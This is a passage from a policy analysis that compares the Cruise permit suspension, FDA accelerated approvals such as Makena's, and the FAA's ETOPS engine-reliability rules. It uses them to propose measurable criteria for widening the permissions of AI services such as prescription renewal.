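The DMV's rules let it suspend a permit before holding a hearing. Cruise had five days to request one, which the DMV would have had to hold within 21 days of the request, but the request would not have lifted the suspension. The suspension had no set length, according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), and Cruise had to show that it had fixed the problem before the DMV would lift it. Cruise's authority to carry passengers lapsed when the DMV suspended its permit, because the CPUC had made that authority depend on the permit.

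The DMV also needed to find only that the performance of Cruise's cars made them unsafe, not that they crashed more often than human drivers. One crash could not have shown a higher crash rate, especially one that a human driver had started. The company's misrepresentation of safety information gave the DMV a separate ground, which probably made the decision easier politically, since an agency that says a company misled it doesn't have to admit that it misjudged the company.

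Few passengers suffered much, because they could still take a Waymo or a taxi with a driver. Refusing permission for a whole technology would have been harder than suspending one company.

An agency that can act this quickly can also shut down a good service by mistake, and because the shutdown would have no end date, the company would depend on the agency's willingness to reconsider. That risk was small here because the software was faulty, and Cruise recalled it in November. California's 2026 rules allow smaller restrictions, which should make a mistake less harmful. The ability to act quickly also didn't help during the 11 days between the crash and the arrival of the full video, when Cruise's driverless cars kept running.

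### The penalties and the end of the business

Hull and Welch (2023) reported in *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* that Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country within days of the suspension. The chief executive and several other leaders left.

The fines came later and were small. The California Public Utilities Commission could fine Cruise up to $7,500 a day, and the *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023) counted 15 days of withheld information. Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise agreed to pay the full $112,500. Cruise also paid the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration $1.5 million under a September 2024 settlement. In November it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year agreement that let prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise broke the terms.

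Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone at Cruise meant to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" mentality. But Cruise had commissioned the review, and the firm did not interview the regulators. Cruise later reached a criminal settlement over a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The company accepted responsibility for the charge, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California).

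General Motors, Cruise's owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business on 10 December 2024, after spending nearly $10 billion on it since 2016, according to IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*. General Motors' *GM to refocus autonomous driving development on personal vehicles* (2024) gives the cost of expansion and growing competition as the reasons, and doesn't mention the suspension. The suspension must have made both problems worse, since Cruise earned nothing from driverless rides in San Francisco while Waymo kept growing there. For a company like this, losing permission is a far stronger deterrent than a fine. The three fines came to about $2.1 million, and General Motors expected to save more than that every day, or over $1 billion a year.

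The federal settlement, NHTSA's *Consent Order*, required Cruise to report every 90 days on the benchmarks it thought it needed to meet before expanding, and on any that would make it cut back. Cruise would have chosen the benchmarks, though it had to agree with NHTSA on which safety measures to report. General Motors closed the business 75 days after the order, so nobody learned whether the reports would have helped.

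### Drugs approved before the proof is in

The FDA gave three of pembrolizumab's uses accelerated approval because patients' tumours had shrunk. Since 1992 the agency has been able to grant such approval for serious diseases when an indirect measure, such as tumour shrinkage, is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as longer life. The firm can sell the drug while it runs a trial it has promised to do to confirm the benefit. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval. Patients with few other options get drugs years earlier this way, but some of those drugs don't work.

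A firm has less reason to finish the confirmatory trial quickly once its drug is on sale. Suppose a drug earns $200 million a year from an unconfirmed use, and the trial has a 40% chance of failing and ending those sales. Each year of delay then preserves $80 million in sales on average. A firm that is sure its drug will pass the trial gains much less from delay.

Evidence from cancer drugs fits this account. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 uses that eventually won full approval, and found that those that showed little benefit or raised safety concerns at the start took longer to get it. The delay may not mean that firms were stalling, because a trial can take longer to detect a small benefit than a large one.

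Many confirming trials have been late. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the US health department's inspector general, counted 278 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2021. Of these, 104 still had incomplete trials, and 35 of the 104 had trials past their original completion dates, four of them by 5 to 12 years. The figure of 35 out of 104 understates the problem, because many of the unfinished trials were not yet due. In a study described by HCPLive that looked only at trials completed or due by September 2021, 54 of 100 were late.

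Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs with overdue trials. Some of those drugs may work, so the money may not all have been wasted.

Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, followed 167 cancer uses given accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024 the FDA had fully approved 102, 31 had been withdrawn and 34 were still waiting. The withdrawn uses had stayed on the label for a median of 3.8 years. The median was also 3.8 years where the confirming trial had begun before approval, but 7.3 years where it hadn't. The evidence for starting trials early is suggestive, because there were only 31 withdrawals and the times varied widely in both groups.

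### Makena

In February 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a weekly injection to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. In the original trial of 463 women, those on the drug were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks, which the FDA took as a sign that their babies would be healthier.

The confirming trial enrolled about 1,700 women. Its results, announced in March 2019, showed no reduction in premature births and no improvement in the babies' health. That October the FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal a year later, and the firm used its right to a hearing. At the hearing, in October 2022, the advisers voted 14 to 1 against keeping the drug on the market. The FDA ended the approval in April 2023, according to MedPath.

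Makena was therefore on sale for 12 years, including four after the second trial failed and two and a half after FDA staff proposed removing it. The firm had some grounds for objecting. Most women in that trial lived outside the United States and had a lower risk of premature birth, so the firm could argue that the drug still helped Americans at higher risk. Makena was also the only drug approved to reduce that risk. But under the procedure at the time, patients kept receiving it during the dispute, even though the best evidence was that it didn't help them.

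### The powers Congress added in 2022

In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The law also requires firms to report on the trial's progress every six months, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. It also made withdrawing approval quicker, according to the USC Schaeffer Center (2025), a health policy research centre. Instead of a full hearing, the firm now gets notice, a meeting, a written appeal and, in some cases, a session of outside advisers. The public can also comment.

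The FDA has used both powers. Fierce Pharma's *'Most' cancer meds approved under FDA's accelerated pathway couldn't prove survival benefit* reported that in March 2024 the agency rejected two applications from Regeneron for a blood cancer drug because the confirming trials had not progressed far enough. A month earlier, it had withdrawn Pepaxto, another blood cancer drug, in the first use of the new procedure. The withdrawal took about seven months from the formal proposal, compared with 30 for Makena, though Pepaxto's maker had stopped selling it in the United States in 2021 and so had less to defend.

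Withdrawals come sooner than they used to. RAPS reported on a study that found the time from accelerated approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 between 2013 and 2023. The new law can't explain much of the fall, because most of that period came before it. RAPS also noted that 18 of the 35 withdrawals the inspector general had counted by 2022 had happened since January 2021. In April 2021, the FDA's advisers publicly reviewed cancer uses whose trials had failed, and several firms voluntarily gave up uses around that time. The fall may also partly reflect the large share of recent approvals. A quarter of all accelerated approvals up to 2021 dated from 2020 and 2021, so any early withdrawals among them would lower the average.

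The most recent evidence is mixed. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 the FDA withdrew its approval for one use of the lung cancer drug Zepzelca because the confirming trial had not shown longer survival. The FDA had approved that use in June 2020, more than six years earlier. It left a second use in place, which shows that it can narrow a drug's scope without removing the drug. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) found that many of the studies the FDA orders after approval were still behind schedule or overdue, though that finding covers more than accelerated approvals.

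The FDA has also resisted limits on its own discretion. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* found problems with 3 of 24 approvals. The agency had granted all three despite doubts among its own reviewers or advisers. The inspector general recommended that the FDA define when a drug must go before its internal council on accelerated approval. The FDA disagreed, and the recommendation lapsed in May 2026.

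Stricter conditions could also lead firms to avoid the scheme. RAPS reported that a study of 385 cancer drug approvals from 2006 to 2025 raised the concern that the FDA now uses accelerated approval too little, while more approvals rest on trials without a comparison group. If such a drug gets regular approval from the start, its maker has no confirmatory trial that could fail, and the FDA will find it harder to withdraw the drug.

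### What speeds withdrawal

| | Cruise's driverless permits | Makena's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Suspension, then a hearing on request | Hearing, then withdrawal |
| Who had to make the case | Cruise, to get the permits back | The FDA, to end the approval |
| During the dispute | Cars off the road | Drug on sale |
| Alternatives for users | Waymo and ordinary taxis | No other approved drug |
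| Time from the failure | 22 days | About 4 years |

The law explains only part of the difference in speed. In the Cruise case, a woman was trapped under a car, so the harm was visible and its cause obvious, whereas nobody could tell which premature births a better drug than Makena would have prevented. A regulator with the powers used against Cruise might still have hesitated over Makena. But if a failed trial had suspended sales until the firm made its case, the drug could not have stayed on sale for four years while the regulator decided.

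Regulators and insurers can sometimes narrow a product's use without a formal withdrawal. ICER's *Strengthening the FDA’s Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026) describes safety concerns about Elevidys, a $3.2 million gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease, after several children died following treatment. In July 2025 the FDA asked its maker, Sarepta, to stop shipping it. Sarepta refused, then agreed within days, and the FDA later limited the label to patients who can still walk. After the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2021, Medicare restricted payment for it, and its maker abandoned it in 2024. These routes can be quick, but they depend on publicity or on who is paying.

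A duty to report matters as much as the power to suspend, since an agency can't act on a failure it doesn't know about. Cruise had such a duty and still left out the most important fact. California learned of it from another agency, and could act on the omission because its rules made misrepresentation by itself a ground for suspension. Without that rule, a firm that concealed a failure might have been able to keep operating until the regulator proved the danger.

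An expiry date changes what the firm gains from waiting. If the drug in the earlier example lost its approval after five years without a confirmed benefit, each further year of delay would cost the firm $200 million in sales instead of preserving $80 million on average. The European Union's conditional approvals for medicines last one year, but regulators can renew them repeatedly. An expiry date is only useful if the regulator is willing to enforce it, and Revolut's 12-month limit in Britain passed without a decision. An expiry date can also remove a drug that works because its trial was slow to find patients, which is a danger with rare diseases. Sarepta's Exondys, approved in 2016 for the same muscle-wasting disease as Elevidys, still had no confirming result after eight years, and an automatic expiry would have taken it from patients without anyone knowing whether it helped them.

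## How to write expansion criteria that hold

Aviation regulators faced the problem of widening a permission safely long before AI. Since the 1980s, US officials have let two-engine airliners fly farther and farther from the nearest airport, based largely on how often their engines stop in flight. The rules are called ETOPS, originally short for extended-range operation with two-engine airplanes.

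### From 60 minutes to 180 and beyond

A two-engine airliner that loses an engine over an ocean has to reach an airport on the remaining one. *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), published by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives the history of the limit on how far these airliners can fly from an airport. From 1953, they had to stay within 60 minutes' flying time of an adequate airport, measured at their speed on one engine. By the 1980s they had jet engines, which were much more reliable than the piston engines of 1953, and in June 1985 the FAA made it possible for them to fly routes up to 120 minutes from an airport.

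The FAA's *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (1985) set the terms for approving extended-range flights by twin-engine aircraft. Each combination of aircraft and engine normally needed 250,000 engine hours of service across the world fleet, counting each engine's hours separately. Each airline also needed 12 months' experience with that combination. The chance of both engines failing independently had to be no more than 1 in 100 million per hour, but the FAA set no limit on the rate of shutdowns of a single engine.

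In December 1988 the FAA raised the maximum to 180 minutes and added such a limit. Its current rule, *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, has three limits, which apply to the average over the past 12 months.

| Maximum time from an airport | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine hours | Service normally required |
|---|---:|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 250,000 engine hours |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 250,000 engine hours; the 1988 terms also asked for a year at 120 minutes |
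| Over 180 minutes | 0.01 | 250,000 engine hours |

A rough calculation shows how these limits relate to the 1985 standard. At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the chance that one of two engines stops in a given hour is 1 in 10,000. The chance that the other stops during a two-hour flight to safety is also 1 in 10,000, so the chance that both stop is 1 in 100 million. With 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours and a three-hour flight to safety, it is about 1 in 400 million. The FAA therefore allowed longer single-engine flights only when the engines were reliable enough to make a double failure less likely than before.

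The required 250,000 hours of service are also enough to test the limit of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, which allows five shutdowns over that period. An engine with a true rate of 0.05 would average 12.5 shutdowns and have only a 1.5% chance of five or fewer. California's 50,000 test miles, by contrast, are far too few to measure a death rate.

If a fleet's shutdown rate rises, the manufacturer has to investigate and report any cause in its design. The FAA can then order repairs, or reduce or withdraw the permission, but it doesn't do so automatically. FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003) explains that a single shutdown can push a small fleet far over the limit. If an airline flies 20,000 engine hours a year, one shutdown brings its rate to 0.05 per 1,000 hours. The FAA therefore looks for the cause first, and may leave an airline's permission unchanged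 if the fault lies in the engine's design.

### The Boeing 777 and the 737

Boeing wanted its new 777 to have 180-minute approval from its first day in service. Under the 1988 terms, twenty aircraft flying 4,000 hours a year each would have taken about 19 months to log the required 250,000 engine hours, and would then have needed another year with 120-minute approval.

The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) let Boeing substitute other evidence. Boeing had to design the engine installation to prevent shutdowns, correct the causes of past failures on its other aircraft, and report new problems promptly. One engine of each type had to complete 3,000 simulated flights on the ground, and a 777 fitted with each engine type had to make 1,000 real flights. The FAA's rationale was that 99% of the problems behind past shutdowns had appeared within 3,000 flights.

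Two of the seven commenters on the plan objected to approval without airline service. One proposed starting at 120 minutes and allowing 180 only after 20,000 engine hours, or 50,000 for an engine with new technology. The FAA replied that its requirements together were an acceptable substitute for airline service.

*Boeing's 777 Will Be Tops When It Comes To Etops* (The Seattle Times, 1993) defended the plan against critics who said Boeing was offering "just a checklist of precautions". It cited the test flights and the record of the older Boeing 767, which had had 15 engine shutdowns on the long-range part of more than 312,000 flights, none of which led to disaster. After the tests, a manager at United Airlines told the reporter Norris that they had "virtually flown the wings off it".

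The first 777s entered service in June 1995. The FAA reported in *Special Conditions* (2003) that none of the three original engine types had a shutdown in its first year. Their shutdown rates later peaked at 0.018, 0.021 and 0.016, so one briefly exceeded the limit of 0.02, although the FAA says all three stayed within it. Engineers also found significant design faults in every type after approval.

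The FAA concluded that a closer look at the test engines could have revealed most of these faults. Inspectors had seen the early signs when they took the engines apart, but had classed them as minor. Most of the 1,000 flights were also short, and only 91 lasted two hours or more. Even if the flights had averaged two hours, an aircraft with ten times the permitted shutdown rate would have had a 45% chance of completing all 1,000 without a shutdown.

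Boeing's new generation of 737s shows that a short clean record can mislead. The FAA had agreed to consider these aircraft for 120-minute approval after only 15,000 engine hours, partly because Boeing had put them through much of the 777's test programme. The aircraft reached that total in April 1998 with no engine shutdowns. By the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as 0.2 per 1,000 hours, four times the limit. Six shutdowns followed between May and July, and the rate peaked at 0.085 per 1,000 hours.

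The FAA had not finished its assessment, so it withheld approval until the rate had fallen to 0.020 and the fleet had logged more than 300,000 engine hours. It argued that Boeing's reporting system would have caught the problems in time even if approval had come earlier. That may be true, but the fleet was growing so fast that new failures appeared before engineers had corrected the old ones. This is good evidence for limiting how quickly a newly approved product can spread, as Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend for new technologies.

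Commercial pressure continued after the 777's success. In 1999 US airlines asked to fly up to 207 minutes from an alternate airport in the North Pacific. Pilots' groups supported them and requested "accelerated processing". One pilots' union, the APA, objected that "economic desirability does not constitute need", but FAA records that 32 of 44 commenters were in favour. The agency agreed in 2000. By then the 777 had its own service record, and Boeing told Lewis, a trade journalist, that only one of its engines had shut down on the long-range part of a flight in almost five years. FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) turned two decades of guidance into binding regulations.

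### Why the rule suited airliners

Engine shutdowns are unusually convenient to regulate. Crews notice them at once, and they happen often enough to count, unlike the disaster they are closely related to. Airlines around the world fly the same aircraft and report to the same manufacturers. Engine designs change slowly, so past records still describe current engines.

Even so, the shutdown rate misses important dangers. In its 2003 proposal, the FAA said the biggest threat was a shared cause that stops several engines together. An Eastern Airlines jet nearly lost all its engines after mechanics installed the same part incorrectly on each one, and two other airliners had to glide to a landing after running out of fuel. Multiplying the chances of two separate failures doesn't account for shared causes. AI products are especially exposed to them because thousands of copies can run the same faulty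 software.

Driverless taxis have the most in common with airliners. They cover many miles, and their operators report crashes to one agency. But their software changes often, and a car can fail in many unrelated ways, such as passing a stopped school bus or blocking a fire engine.

Software that reads medical scans handles many cases, and most makers leave it unchanged after authorisation. Its mistakes are harder to count because someone has to establish the correct diagnosis, and hospitals don't routinely pool their results.

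AI prescribing has fewer of these advantages. The pilots are small, each company has its own system, and a bad renewal looks like a good one until a physician checks it or the patient falls ill. A regulator therefore has to pay for checks or require them before it can count errors. Criteria are even harder to write for general chatbots, because they have no fixed task on which to measure a failure rate.

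### The parts of a workable criterion

Suppose an AI service renews prescriptions, and a physician checks each one before it goes to the pharmacy. The company wants to drop that check for blood pressure drugs. A criterion for allowing this has eight parts.

**The measure** should be the harm the wider permission could cause, or a more frequent event that leads to it. Here that means renewals that could injure the patient. Utah's concordance rate is easier to collect, but it also counts harmless disagreements.

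**The pass mark** should be a number and allow for chance. The regulator might require 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of renewals are harmful. Checking 300 renewals and finding none harmful would be enough, as would checking about 630 and finding at most two harmful.

**The sample size** affects the firm as well as the public. A product with a 1% error rate has a 5% chance of passing each of those tests. But a good product, with a 0.2% error rate, has only a 55% chance of passing the smaller test, compared with 87% for the larger one. A firm that trusts its product should therefore prefer the larger test if it can afford it. As with Doctronic's drug groups, the minimum sample size should apply to each group separately.

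The people who collect the data should not benefit if the product passes. Outside physicians could review the renewals without knowing what the company's own physicians had decided. If the company has to run the test itself, the regulator should at least see the raw cases and repeat the review on a random sample.

**The definition of the product** determines when the record has to start again. ETOPS approval covers one aircraft with one type of engine. When manufacturers made more powerful versions of the 777's engines, the FAA accepted the original tests but required smaller tests of the changes. A regulator could treat software the same way, requiring a short set of tests for a routine update and a new trial for a different underlying model.

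**An expiry date** makes the firm return with fresh evidence. It works only if the rule also states what happens on that date. For instance, the permission could revert to its previous scope, so that patients keep the service but a physician checks the renewals again.

**An automatic step back** needs a threshold that a product will rarely cross by chance. Suppose that once the prior checks end, outside physicians audit 500 renewals each month, and the checks return if they find five or more harmful ones in a month. A product with an error rate of 0.2% would trigger the checks' return by chance in about 4% of years. If its error rate rose to 2%, the checks would have a 97% chance of returning in the first month. A single severe injury could also bring the checks back while someone finds the cause.

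**The power to amend** the criterion should be limited, and its use should be public. The FAA learned this from its early ETOPS approvals. Between 1985 and 1989 it had no fixed reliability standard, so it kept ordering changes to aircraft it had already approved as new faults appeared. Airlines complained that they had no say. In 1990 the agency decided to require such changes only through its formal procedure for safety orders, and only if an aircraft was missing its reliability target or was otherwise unsafe.

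### How existing schemes compare

| | ETOPS | California driverless permits | New uses of US drugs | US change control plans | Singapore digital banks | Utah acne pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Engine shutdowns | Test miles, with failures reported | Outcome named before the trial | Performance named in the plan | Capital and milestones | Physician agreement and missed hard stops |
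| Pass mark | 0.05, 0.02 or 0.01 per 1,000 hours | None for results | Statistical test, then judgement | Set in the plan | S$1.5 billion of capital, plus judgement | 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |
| Sample | 250,000 engine hours | 50,000 miles per phase; 25,000 to extend | Set for each trial | Set in the plan | Not applicable | "Hundreds of cases" |
| Who collects data | Airlines and manufacturers | Company | Company | Maker | Bank | Company, with outside checks |
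| Same product | One aircraft and engine type | New model needs approval; software update does not | Same drug | Only listed changes | Same bank | One named product |
| Expiry | None | None for deployment | Normally none | Normally none | 3 to 5 years, as a guide | 12 months, up to 3 years in all |
| Step back | FAA decides | DMV decides, at once if necessary | FDA decides | Maker drops a failed update | Regulator decides | Automatic after a serious event |
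| Who may amend | FAA, in public | DMV, in public | Congress and FDA, in public | FDA, on a new application | Regulator | All parties to a published contract |

No scheme has all eight parts. Most of those with numerical pass marks leave officials to decide whether to return a product to closer supervision. Utah's acne pilot has pass marks and makes that return automatic, but its terms are vague about the sample. Regulators could combine the best existing terms without inventing new ones. Utah could take its sample sizes from drug trials, and California could borrow Utah's automatic return to closer supervision.

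ETOPS also lets officials depart from its numerical thresholds. Each shutdown limit applies "unless otherwise approved by the FAA", and the agency can accept fewer than 250,000 hours if the applicant has other suitable evidence. The rule also keeps a path to approval that requires only 15,000 engine hours and most of the tests used for the 777, despite what happened with the 737.

### Objections to fixed criteria

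Firms have an incentive to meet a published target even when doing so doesn't improve safety. If the FAA counted only shutdowns, an airline could improve its figures by telling pilots to keep a failing engine running. The FAA's rule prevents this by also requiring airlines to report engines that lost power without a shutdown, and to give the cause of each event. A prescribing company could similarly fill its sample with easy renewals, so each group of drugs needs its own minimum.

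Firms can also repeat a test until their product passes by chance. A product with a 5% chance of passing a test has a 14% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts. The criterion should therefore set how many attempts a firm gets, and count the failed ones.

No wording can prevent every attempt to game expansion criteria. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) uses the term "reactive" risks for dangers that arise when firms respond to a rule, for example by circumventing it. It recommends that regulators prepare to cope with harm as well as prevent it. An automatic step back to a narrower approval does this, because injuries trigger it even if the firm gamed the original test.

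Fixed criteria can also go out of date. The 60-minute limit of 1953 still applied to two-engine jets three decades later, although the FAA had allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean since the 1970s. The 777's tests needed correction in less than ten years. In 2003 the FAA proposed replacing the 1,000 mostly short flights with longer ones that included emergency diversions, and requiring a complete inspection of the test engine. It published its reasons, invited comments and issued the final version that October.

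*Adaptive Regulation* recommends this kind of learning as the default for emerging technologies, with periodic reviews and updates. That is sensible when nobody yet knows which failures matter, but a regulator that can update its criteria at any time faces the commitment problem again.

A timetable removes much of this conflict. The regulator could review the criterion every two years, publish its evidence, and apply changes only to tests that have not begun. A firm halfway through a trial would then be judged on the terms in place when it paid for the trial. For urgent safety findings, the regulator could use its power to suspend the product without changing the criterion.

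The most serious objection is that a fixed criterion may keep a good product from people who need it. The 777 seems to support this. Its engines mostly stayed within the limit, so a wait of two years or more would have cost airlines and passengers a lot for little obvious gain in safety. The shorter wait that one commenter proposed might not have exposed the faults either, because none of the engines had a shutdown in its first year.

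The FAA let Boeing earn the same permission with tests instead of a service record, under conditions it published before the tests began. An AI firm could earn permission the same way, by running its system on past cases, deliberately trying to make it fail, and investigating even minor oddities. On the 737, good test results and 15,000 clean hours did not reveal faults that appeared within weeks, so regulators should not accept such evidence too readily. A regulator that does accept it should let the product spread slowly at first and require prompt reports of every failure. The 777 began with a small fleet and such a reporting system, and the FAA credits both with keeping it safe while engineers corrected the faults that the tests had missed.
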